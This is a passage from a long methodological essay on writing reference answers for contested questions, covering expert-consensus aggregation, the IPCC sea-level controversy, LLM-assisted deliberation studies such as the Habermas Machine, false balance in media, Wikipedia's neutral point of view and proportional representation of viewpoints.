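Voting on premises lets through more good drugs than voting on the conclusion, but also more bad ones. It also lets the builder of a reference answer put different premises to different groups. Whether the gain outweighs the side effects is partly a value question, so patients can vote on that premise and researchers on the first.

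The builder can also include a claim only if more than two thirds of the experts accept it. For any three claims that pass, fewer than a third of the experts reject each one, so at least one expert accepts all three. A consistent expert can't accept three claims that contradict each other, so no contradictory set of three can pass. However, this rule can leave the summary empty, as in the drug example, where no claim gets more than two thirds.

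With four linked claims, the cut-off for consensus has to be above three quarters to rule out contradictions. A Delphi study with twelve experts and a 75% cut-off could therefore produce a contradictory summary. Suppose a recommendation depends on three premises, and a different group of three experts rejects each one. Nine experts then accept each premise, but nine also reject the recommendation because they each reject one of its premises, so the summary would report consensus for every premise and against the recommendation.

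For most reference answers, it is better to report the split. In the drug case, the writer would report that two of the three experts think the drug lowers deaths, two think the gain would outweigh the side effects, and only one accepts both claims and would prescribe it. A checker could then accept a reply that recommends the drug or advises against it, but would mark down a reply that called the experts unanimous.

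### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Experts who agree on everything may still all be wrong. Goldman's argument about followers who repeat an expert's opinion gives one reason. Miller looks for a more general test, and argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge best explains it. The other explanations to rule out are luck, a shared error and a decision to look united, as in 1956. He proposes three conditions, which a group can meet to varying degrees.

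Miller calls the first condition social calibration. The experts must share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, and mean the same thing by their key terms. His example of failure is the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. On one account, countries standardised their population data but left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so each could act as if the others agreed with it. But experts don't need to share every belief. Physicists use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics and disagree about what it implies about reality, so their consensus covers the mathematics and its predictions.

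Miller's next condition is apparent consilience of evidence. Several kinds of evidence must seem to support the conclusion, and the group must not ignore evidence that seems to contradict it. He asks only for apparent support because researchers have no single accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence.

The remaining condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemistry, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all the studies. The different kinds of evidence still agree, but the funding now explains the consensus better than knowledge does. So the group should include people with different employers, funders and backgrounds.

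Diverse, independent experts can still agree on a mistake if they lack good evidence, because different biases can push in the same direction. For about thirty years, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Miller lists several separate reasons the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the idea that bacteria were to blame, the accepted theory was that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies had little interest in a one-time cure. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make his case, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

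One objection is that science produced good theories long before it was diverse. Miller replies that those earlier agreements among scientists may have deserved less trust than they got, because a narrow group considers fewer alternatives. This is a plausible general warning, but it doesn't tell a builder how much to discount any particular finding. Differences in funding are easier to check and bear more directly on the streets question. If every planner who supports closures works for the city, the builder should look for some who don't.

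Steve Fuller objects that when experts agree for different reasons, their reasons may contradict each other when combined, much like the votes on the drug. Miller answers that joining a consensus means accepting a claim as the group's position, which a person can do without believing it. That seems right, but then the record should state that the experts accepted the summary, not that they all believe it.

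Miller doesn't require unanimity. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it only 0.6% of the time, but more than 90 will accept it about 97% of the time.

Hulme thinks the IPCC has particular trouble meeting these conditions because it combines disciplines with different standards of evidence, and because choosing authors for their expertise can conflict with choosing them by nationality.

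### What consensus left out about the ice sheets

The best-known complaint about the IPCC's method is that agreement hid a serious risk. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 cm by 2100. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, pointed out that these figures excluded faster ice flow from Greenland and West Antarctica, even though the West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. Because the report left out the least understood process, its upper figure was lower than in the previous report, and the uncertainty seemed to have shrunk.

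The IPCC's authors left out the estimate because they decided that experts didn't agree enough to support one. They wrote in the summary that there was no consensus on the size of the effect. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, quotes a later study of the episode, which found that new observations had undermined the ice-sheet models.

Solomon, Alley and colleagues called the complaint misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) and pointed to those verbal warnings. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that readers remember a number in a prominent table and overlook the qualifications, and that people were often citing 59 cm as the maximum without mentioning them.

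The warnings are good evidence that the IPCC didn't conceal the problem, but they are a weaker answer to the complaint that readers would come away with the wrong idea. A reply made of true statements can mislead in this way. Oppenheimer and colleagues also cite the precedent of ozone layer assessments, which played down chemical reactions missing from the models until scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 and later traced it to those reactions.

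The IPCC need not have agreed on a number nobody trusted. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggest collecting separate estimates from experts, or having small competing teams write short reports. Such estimates might also stick in readers' minds, so the builder should state the uncertainty alongside the number. The IPCC did something like this in 2021, when it gave a likely range and added that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

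### A language model as mediator

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether language models could write a statement that a divided group would accept. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups, usually of five people, discussed questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Each round took about 15 minutes:

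1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model wrote many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, and the system combined these rankings as in an election. The voting rule prevented near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
4. The group rated and ranked the best candidates, and each person privately criticised the winner.
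5. The system wrote revised statements using the critiques. The group ranked these, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults, most of them from an online recruitment platform. Only the 200 people in a final "virtual citizens' assembly" formed a representative sample. (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) wrongly describes the whole sample as representative.)

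Tessler and colleagues compared the system with people by training one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offering a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators weren't professionals, and neither side's statement went through a round of critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

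Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Those are the qualities a reference answer needs most.

Groups preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, people ranked revisions that used their critiques above statements from a version of the system that wasn't given the critiques, so they didn't prefer the revisions only because they came last.

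Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of people on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and an even split scores 0. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score didn't change in a comparison experiment where people read each other's opinions without a mediator.

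Some of this movement was towards the majority. Its support grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority's grew in 20% to 26%. Yet the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers estimated these weights from each text's position on a scale from agreement to disagreement. The scale matched people's own ratings only moderately well (a correlation of 0.64), so the exact weights are uncertain.

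None of this shows that the statements were true. The machine doesn't check facts, and the virtual assembly left out the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies hear. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) makes the same point, that the machine looks for common ground among people who are already informed. A builder could give it experts' written judgements instead, but the participants in these experiments were members of the public, so we don't know how well it would work for experts. The underlying model is also long out of date.

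Critics have since questioned the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's (2025) argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of deliberation. It also cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that choosing what the system optimises already implies a view of what deliberation is for.

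Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) similarly defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it deeply. This is a fair defence, but a system that selects for endorsement may still favour statements that skip the hardest part of a dispute. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that Polis, the voting tool that Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted, avoids this problem by mapping opinion groups.

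*Habermolt* identifies participants' attention as the bottleneck, since they still have to read, write and come back. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An expert panel might lose its sceptics in the same way, and the remaining members would agree more easily.

### Recording dissent

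The easiest way to get every expert to sign a summary is to make it vague. On the streets question, planners and disability advocates might all accept that "closures can affect accessibility for some groups", but a planner may take this to mean a detour of a few minutes, while an advocate may take it to mean that some people can no longer reach a clinic. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to keep findings general enough to fit the evidence but not so general that they lose their meaning.

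The builder can test for this by asking each expert, separately, what would make the sentence false. One question might be whether it would still be true if disabled residents made as many trips as before. If the experts answer differently, they have agreed on words only. The builder should then split the sentence into a part they do accept and a part they dispute:

> Disabled residents made fewer trips to the closed streets. Three of the five experts think exempting disabled drivers would restore most of these trips. The other two doubt it, because many of the affected residents travel by taxi.

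Experts are less comfortable signing this version, but a checker can use it. A reply claiming that exemptions will solve the problem now contradicts the reference, whereas it would have passed under the vague sentence.

For each disputed claim, the record should contain the experts' private judgements from before the discussion, their final judgements, and the reasons for any change. Dissenters should write their own objection, say what evidence would change their minds, and approve any shorter version that goes into the summary. Otherwise, readers may learn that some people disagreed, but not what they thought or why. Hulme quotes an example from the foreword to the IPCC's first report, which mentions "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate".

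Some scientists and politicians fear that publishing dissent weakens a report's authority. Hulme describes the opposite argument, that publishing minority views shows readers the process was fair. He points out that courts and parliaments keep their authority without unanimous votes. A company could still pay someone to disagree, so the record should list dissenters' funding, as it does for everyone else.

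## Deciding how much space each position gets

Once the experts' judgements and dissents are in the record, the builder has to fit them into a text of limited length. One part of the streets question is whether closing more streets would reduce injuries across the city. Suppose 90 of 100 road-safety researchers think it would, while the other 10 expect drivers to move to neighbouring streets and cause as many injuries there. The builder has 500 words to cover both positions.

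### Four rules for 500 words

The builder could give each position equal space, or base the space on how many people hold the position, how prominent it is in reliable sources, or how strong its evidence is. The figures for residents, sources and evidence in this table are hypothetical.

| Rule | What the builder goes by | Words for the majority | Words for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Two positions | 250 | 250 |
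| Number of holders, among researchers | 90 against 10 | 450 | 50 |
| Number of holders, among residents | 60% against 40% | 300 | 200 |
| Prominence in reliable sources | 32 reports against 8 | 400 | 100 |
| Strength of evidence | A 95% chance that the majority is right | 475 | 25 |

Equal space is simple, and it suits a value question on which people are about evenly split. But each position's share depends on how the builder divides the positions. If the builder separated the 90 researchers into those who expect a large fall in injuries and those who expect a small one, the dissenters' space would drop from 250 words to 167.

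How many people hold a position depends on which population is counted. Counting published sources can give yet another result, because ten prolific dissenters may write a fifth of the reports.

No standard formula turns evidence grades into word counts, so the 95% in the table has to be the builder's judgement. The rule could even favour the minority. For example, if the dissenters had done the only study that counted injuries on neighbouring streets, a builder might reasonably give them more than half the space.

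Some of the 500 words will also go to facts that all the researchers accept. If those take up 200 words, a tenth of the remaining space is 30 words, which is just enough for a position, its support and some evidence:

> Ten of the hundred researchers expect drivers to move to neighbouring streets and cause injuries there. The one study that counted those injuries found a small rise.

In a 100-word answer with the same proportions, the dissenters would get six words. "Some researchers disagree" would fit, but the reader wouldn't learn what they think or why. The builder should set a minimum length for any position the answer includes, even if a short answer is then not strictly proportional.

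### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

The best-known rule for allotting space is Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy. It asks editors to represent, fairly and in proportion, all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) explains the policy to outside researchers. Four of its five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia.

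Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy has separate requirements for tone and weight. On tone, editors should avoid loaded language and should not state opinions as facts or facts as opinions. "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" breaks this rule because it makes a fact sound like an opinion. On weight, editors should give each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources, which the policy calls due weight.

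An article can meet one requirement and fail the other. An editor could describe both groups of road-safety researchers in neutral language but spend nine paragraphs on the ten dissenters, or divide the space correctly but call the dissenters stubborn. Johnson and colleagues note that most quantitative research on Wikipedia's neutrality covers only tone. Software can judge tone from the article alone, but judging weight requires knowing what the article leaves out.

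Editors are also supposed to describe a dispute without settling it or looking for a middle ground. If one group of researchers predicts a 10% fall in injuries and another predicts no change, an article shouldn't conclude that injuries will fall by 5%, which would be a third position that perhaps nobody holds.

The right weight also depends on the subject of the article. Including the belief that the Earth is flat in an article about the Earth would give it undue weight, but the belief can have its own article because of its long history. Similarly, a builder answering "Why do some researchers doubt that closures reduce injuries?" should give the ten dissenters most of the space.

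### Choosing a baseline

To show that an article gives a view too much or too little space, a critic has to compare the article with something else. Johnson and colleagues call this comparison the baseline, and warn that no neutral body of knowledge exists to serve as one. They suggest choosing it to suit the subject:

- news reports for recent events;
- textbooks or encyclopedias written by experts for history and science;
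- other language editions of Wikipedia for topics specific to a culture.

Researchers should say why they chose a baseline and what they think any difference from it means. A difference in weight may have another cause, such as length. Earlier research found that English Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica differed on US politics largely because Wikipedia's articles were longer and covered more topics.

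Critics should also find out where an imbalance began. If newspapers never reported the complaints of disabled residents, a Wikipedia article will lack them because its editors had nothing to cite, and a builder needs to interview residents. If newspapers did report the complaints but the Wikipedia editors cited other articles, those editors are responsible, and the builder only needs to read more widely.

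Johnson and colleagues advise against relying on a single system for rating sources, because rating systems measure different things and a newspaper's slant can vary from story to story. Ratings also have limited coverage. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of 29 million Wikipedia citations in which Yang and Colavizza could match only 16.6% to a political polarisation score and 10.4% to a reliability rating.

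For a reference answer, this means choosing a baseline before counting, then repeating the count with a second baseline. If the dissenters would get 50 words by one count and 100 by the other, the record should include both numbers, so that a checker can accept a reply that gives the dissenters between 50 and 100 words.

### Why the argument moves to the sources

Someone still has to decide which sources are reliable, even though due weight seems to spare the builder from judging the dispute. In the table, 32 reports support the majority and eight support the minority. Suppose campaign groups or consultants wrote six of the minority's eight reports, and transport departments wrote 16 of the majority's reports about their own closures.

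| Sources the builder accepts | Majority | Minority | Words for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 32 | 8 | 100 |
| All except campaign groups and consultants | 32 | 2 | 29 |
| All except transport departments | 16 | 8 | 167 |

A builder could defend either exclusion, since both remove authors with an interest in the result. But the space given to dissenters varies almost sixfold depending on which sources are excluded, even though nobody has said anything new about injuries. People who want to change the answer can therefore argue about which sources to include rather than about the streets themselves.

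Wikipedia limits this problem by distinguishing biased sources, which present one point of view, from unreliable ones, which misrepresent facts. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a government source, which may be one-sided but is a good source for the government's own position. A builder following this approach would keep both the campaign groups and the transport departments unless they got facts wrong, and would say who wrote what.

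Wikipedia has no complete list of approved sources either. Editors judge a source for a particular use, and discuss difficult cases on a public noticeboard. At the time of the paper, English Wikipedia generally accepted Forbes articles by staff but not by outside contributors, and accepted HuffPost except on politics. Wikipedia also has stricter sourcing standards for biomedical articles. These distinctions seem sensible, but editors reached them by arguing, and a reader who thinks an article is slanted can say that the decisions about its sources were slanted too.

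A builder can at least avoid treating agreement with the majority as a sign that a source is reliable. That reasoning is circular, and it gives the majority nearly all the space whatever the evidence shows. Better criteria, such as whether the source explains its method, publishes its data and corrects mistakes, don't depend on what the source concludes. Ten newspaper stories about one study should also count as one source, for the reason Goldman gives about experts who follow a leader.

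### Evidence on false balance

The standard example of false balance is American reporting on climate change. For *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, for articles on global warming from 1988 to 2002. They selected 636 news articles from the total of 3,543 and classified each by how it treated two questions.

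The first was whether humans were contributing to global warming, which 340 of the articles covered.

| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Only the case for a human contribution | 5.88% |

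Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with IPCC reports and concluded that the balanced articles misled readers about what scientists thought. In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution, but from 1990 balanced accounts became common, as a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople grew prominent in the news.

On the second question, what to do about global warming, 78.20% of 367 articles gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts the finding about the science, objects that the paper confuses what the science shows with what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because scientists may agree that warming is dangerous, but whether a government should make emission cuts compulsory depends partly on values. The 52.65% figure is therefore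 much better evidence of false balance than the 78.20% figure.

The study also measured newspaper coverage, so it doesn't show what readers believed. It compared all 15 years of coverage with much the same scientific consensus, although the consensus grew firmer during that time, so some of the balanced articles from 1990 may have been fair when they appeared.

The BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011) raised similar concerns about broadcasting. The Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to assess the broadcaster's science coverage, and a team at Imperial College London analysed a sample of programmes from 2009 and 2010. Jones thought the coverage was generally very good, and the team found no significant factual errors. He mainly criticised the BBC for applying its impartiality rules too rigidly and giving marginal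 opinions too much attention.

One of Jones's examples was the claim that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, causes autism. He cites a survey from the height of the scare in which most people thought the evidence must be equally strong on both sides because the media had given them equal time. By then experts had thoroughly discredited the claim. Another was a 2010 radio item about genetically modified potatoes. A campaigner spoke for longer than the scientist running the trial, and the presenter did not challenge a series of inaccurate statements.

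Jones based this criticism mostly on interviews and on programmes he picked out, so the review doesn't show how often false balance occurred. He allowed that the scientists who complained to him might be wrong. He also treated climate policy, but not the existence of warming, as a legitimate subject for debate, the distinction Inkstain wanted. In a follow-up three years later, the BBC Trust wrote that the finding about rigid impartiality "still resonates today". *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* (Ponsford, 2014) reports that Jones thought the BBC was still making the same mistakes.

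### How paired experts affect readers

An obvious remedy is to quote both sides and tell readers how many experts hold each position. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. He gave all participants the exact distribution of expert opinion. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side, and he told them how he had chosen the comments.

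In three experiments with about 800 Americans in total, the experts were film critics. Participants saw how many critics had given a film good, mixed and bad reviews, then estimated its overall score on a review website. Half the films had very good reviews and half had divided the critics. People who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film. This effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments. It was 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so probably read them more carefully.

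In another experiment, with 393 people in the analysis, each participant saw one statement and the percentages of economists on a panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For instance, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The economists were divided on two of the four statements, including one about the minimum wage.

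The paired comments made participants see less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists accepted, but hardly changed how much agreement they saw on the others. Participants were also less inclined to say that the experts agreed enough on the statements with strong agreement to guide government policy. Seeing the percentages before rather than after the comments made no clear difference.

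The effect was modest and clearer on some measures than others. When Koehler asked participants how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the comments' effect on the gap between their estimates for agreed and divided issues was small enough that it could have been due to chance. People could apparently still use the percentages to predict, even though the experts seemed less united to them. The participants were online workers judging unnamed films and fairly dry economic questions, so people with strong opinions might react differently.

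Other research suggests that telling readers about a consensus does help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes work in which participants gave less weight to people who deny climate change after reading that most experts agree. This is compatible with Koehler's result, since this information can reduce the effect of false balance without removing it.

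If a builder answered the streets question with 250 words for each side and added "90% of researchers support the first view", readers would probably still think the researchers were more divided than they are. Dividing the space 450 to 50 should work better, but this is partly a guess, because Koehler only suggests testing what happens when readers see comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side and did not test it himself.

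The builder should also think about which position to put first. In the experiment with economists, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether there was enough agreement to guide policy. The average rating was 3.25 when the first comment came from an economist who agreed with the statement and 2.87 when it came from one who disagreed.

### When the minority turns out to be right

Jones accepts that experts are sometimes wrong. He gives the example of physics in 1904, when, he says, the president of the Royal Society advised physicists to give up their subject because they had already discovered everything worth knowing. Relativity and quantum mechanics soon overturned much of what they thought they knew. The story may be too neat, and it includes no minority view that an answer could have left out.

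Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's work on stomach ulcers is a better example. In 1984 they reported in The Lancet that they had found bacteria in nearly all the ulcer patients they examined. Suppose two specialists in a hundred then shared their suspicion that bacteria were the cause. A 500-word answer in strict proportion would have given them ten words:

> Two Australian doctors suspect bacteria, but most specialists reject this.

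That leaves no room for what they had found, which was the best reason to take them seriously. Boykoff and Boykoff point out in a footnote that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones. A minority with a new idea therefore needs more words than it would get in proportion to its size.

But giving every such minority extra space would have helped spread the MMR scare, which also began with a small group of researchers and a paper in The Lancet, in 1998. Someone counting supporters or checking the journal's reputation could not have told the two cases apart. When other researchers checked the claims, they found the bacteria too, but large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism.

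Strength of evidence is thus a better guide than the number of holders when new findings arrive faster than experts change their minds. But in the first year, a builder still can't tell from the evidence which minority is right. The builder can write down what would settle the matter, date the answer and check again later. For the ten road-safety researchers, the builder might note that two years of injury counts on neighbouring streets would test their prediction. If the injuries appear there, the dissenters should get much more space, even if most of their colleagues don't yet agree with them.

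Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Parents who believed the MMR claim left their children without protection against measles, and Jones argues that in medicine, caution should sometimes come before journalistic curiosity. An answer about streets can give an uncertain minority view a few more words, because a mistake there does less harm.

### Proportional representation for statements

Parliaments face a similar problem when they allot seats to parties. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applies ideas from the mathematics of voting to texts. People write their opinions, and a language model helps produce a short list of statements that represents the group proportionally.

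If n people share k statements, each statement stands for n/k people. With 100 people and five statements,

n/k = 100/5 = 20

A group of 20 people who agree closely is therefore entitled to a statement, but a group of 10 is not, however strongly its members agree.

The method guarantees only that a large, united group won't be ignored completely. It matches each person to one statement, with 20 people for each. The list is unfair if at least 20 people would all give some other statement a certain rating or higher, and all of them rate their own matched statement lower than that. Suppose 20 residents would give "keep current access" the top rating of 6. The list fails if all 20 are matched to statements they rate 5 or below, but it passes if just one of them gets a statement they rate 6, even if the other 19 dislike theirs.

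The list is built up one statement at a time:

1. Find the statement and the 20 people for whom the lowest rating is as high as possible.
2. Add that statement to the list and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the people who are left.

Among the 100 road-safety researchers, only the majority has 20 people who agree closely, so the first four statements would go to the majority. The remaining ten from the majority and all ten dissenters would have to share the fifth and last statement, so the dissenters would influence only that one. It might say that closures reduce injuries on the closed streets, but that the city should count injuries nearby before closing more streets.

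With ten statements, the threshold drops to 100/10 = 10, and the dissenters have a claim to one of their own. A builder could therefore decide whether a tenth of the researchers can expect a statement just by dividing the same 500 words into five statements of 100 words or ten of 50.

*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a successor with the same main title, allows statements of different lengths and explains why matching people to statements in proportion matters. Suppose a list contains one statement for a view and one of the same length against it. The list has full coverage because everyone can find a statement they agree with, but the equal space is "highly misleading" if far more people hold one view than the other. Proportional matching is stricter and requires the space for an opinion to reflect how common it is.

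Fish and colleagues' guarantee assumes that each statement expresses a whole viewpoint and that one good statement is enough to represent a person. A rating of 5 also has to mean about the same for everyone, because the rule compares people's ratings with a common threshold. The proof also assumes that the language model can always write the best possible statement for a group and predict exactly how each person would rate it.

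They tested how close a real model came to this with 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy. On a scale from 0 to 6, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 on average, and it put pairs of unequal ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was poor at picking out people who might agree on a statement, so the researchers used a separate grouping method for that step. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the five finished statements. Of these people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". That is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but it is one small trial with a now old model.

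The method allots space by the number of people who hold a view, whether or not it is true, so 20 residents who share a false belief have the same claim as 20 who share a true one. It therefore suits the parts of a question that depend on values, such as how much delay a quieter street is worth. Even there, a group can be too small to have a claim of its own. If disabled residents make up a tenth of the city, they fall below the threshold for a list of five statements, even if they all agree. The builder would need at least ten statements, or a separate list for disabled residents.

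## Wording the answer and testing it with people on each side

A draft can give each position the right amount of space and still favour one side through its choice of words. The builder may not notice, because loaded words look neutral to someone who agrees with them. People who hold each position should therefore read the draft before it becomes the reference answer.

### Common wording problems

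Opponents of the street trial might call it a car ban, while supporters might say the city has opened the streets to people. Most people on both sides would probably accept "closed to cars". This table gives other examples of slanted wording.

| Problem | Slanted wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion stated as fact | The closures go too far | Some residents think the closures go too far |
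| Fact stated as opinion | Supporters claim that injuries fell on the trial streets | Injuries fell on the trial streets |
| Verb that assumes a claim is true | Traders now realise that closures bring customers | Most traders in the survey reported more customers |
| Verb that implies a fault | The council forgot to consult couriers | The council did not consult couriers |

Attribution (saying who holds an opinion) solves the first problem but can create false balance. Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives the example of a sentence that attributes the account of the Holocaust to Simon Wiesenthal and adds that David Irving disputes it. Naming one person on each side makes a historical fact look like a dispute between two people. Similarly, "Dr Shah expects fewer injuries, but Dr Lund disagrees" would hide that 90 of the 100 road-safety researchers agree with Dr Shah. The builder should also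 state how many experts hold each view.

One position also has to come first, and Koehler's experiment with economists suggests that the order affects how much agreement readers see. If the evidence clearly favours one position, or clearly more people hold it, the builder can put it first and record the reason. On an evenly divided value question, the builder can show each order to half the test readers and check whether their ratings differ.

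### How a team at Google wrote neutral answers

*Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing procedure that a builder could copy. The team used it to create SHQ-NPOV, a dataset of 300 questions with answers for training a language model to answer controversial questions neutrally. The questions cover 89 topics that are controversial in the United States.

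Four writers did the work. They came from Brazil, France and the United States and had different religious backgrounds, though all were between 20 and 40. They worked in these steps:

1. A writer chose a topic and gathered reliable sources. Some writers also asked friends or relatives with radically different views to explain them.
2. The writer drafted an answer of one or two paragraphs.
3. Other writers, usually two, pointed out missing arguments and words that weren't neutral.
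4. The writer revised the answer until the reviewers approved it. If they still objected after two rounds of revision, the team dropped it.

Before the team set this limit, some answers had gone through five rounds. Writers preferred topics that mattered to them personally, but those answers took more revisions and caused more distress. The team therefore encouraged people to review answers on such topics instead of writing them. This seems a good rule for a builder too. For example, a disabled resident may be the best critic of a paragraph about access that someone else has drafted.

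The writers also produced some slanted answers on purpose, because the training method needed both good and bad examples. They found this much faster than writing good examples, and rather enjoyable.

To check the results, 14 people learned Wikipedia's policy and scored the answers from 0 to 5 for neutrality, with three to five people scoring each answer. About 75% of their scores were within half a point of the answer's average, and 90% were within one point. When Hoffmann and colleagues divided the answers into neutral (an average of at least 3) and not neutral, individual raters matched the final label about 91% of the time.

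These figures somewhat overstate agreement, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, because each rater's own score is part of the average. If one rater gives an answer 3 and two others give it 4.5, the average is 4, so the first rater is one point from the average but 1.5 points from the other two. The choice of answers probably raised agreement too. The team had dropped the answers its own writers couldn't agree on. Raters would also have found 88 of the remaining 300 easy to judge, since these scored 1 or less, mostly because they gave only one side or used insulting language.

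High agreement also shows only that trained people can apply the same rule consistently. The team recruited outside raters for their background in linguistics or a related field, not for their positions on the topics. One answer about lowering the American drinking age to 18 scored 4.33 despite including the claim, without figures, that "a growing number of people" support the change. Someone who wants to keep the limit at 21 might well object to that phrase.

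The team's linguists found that excellent answers included supporting details, such as facts and examples, more often than barely adequate ones did, and oversimplified the issue less often. An answer about the streets that says only "some people have concerns about access" is neutral in tone, but it lacks supporting details and oversimplifies the issue.

A builder should be more careful about copying how Hoffmann and colleagues treat evidence. They decided not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, so a peer-reviewed study and a widespread moral belief can have equal standing in an answer. They wanted readers to understand and empathise with people they disagree with, and they note that this departs sharply from the aims of an encyclopedia. They also excluded topics on which scientists have reached a consensus, which avoids the worst cases of false balance.

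An answer can reasonably give value judgements the same standing as factual evidence. For example, it can present the belief that streets belong to everyone alongside a count of injuries, because no count could refute that belief. But it should not give the same standing to a mistaken belief about the number of injuries.

Hoffmann and colleagues leave open where the positions in an answer should come from, which definition of neutrality is right, and whether their version of Wikipedia's policy is the best one for AI systems. A builder who has to answer a particular question can't drop it if reviewers still disagree after two rounds. The builder should instead record the disputed wording and each side's objection to it, then test alternatives on other readers.

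### The ideological Turing test

In a Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version on Econlib (2011), in which a person tries to pass for someone with the opposite politics. He was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to enter a chat room with five liberals who had social science PhDs. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on which one was the impostor. Krugman would then try the same thing among libertarians.

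A builder can test whether each side recognises its own case. Suppose five residents who want to keep current access each write a paragraph explaining why, and the builder adds the draft's paragraph for that position. Thirty other residents who share the position then read all six and guess which one an outsider wrote. If they can't tell, about five will pick the builder's paragraph by luck. Ten or more would do so only about 2% of the time, so that result would suggest that something in the paragraph sounds wrong to the people it describes. The builder should then ask the readers what it was.

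The readers must not know who wrote what. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried to write as a liberal reports that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He thinks this was partly because they knew his politics and were on their guard, and partly because he used too little aggressive rhetoric. A builder shouldn't try to fix a lack of aggressive rhetoric, because a reference answer should give each side's reasons without its insults. The builder can avoid the problem by asking the residents to write their paragraphs in a calm tone.

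Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned the idea into an experiment on veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. They asked 600 people, 100 from each side of each topic, to write three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Other participants then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons. A writer passed if opponents agreed with the writer's imitation at least as much as with reasons written by their own side. Brand and colleagues found high mutual understanding on all three topics. Writers who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

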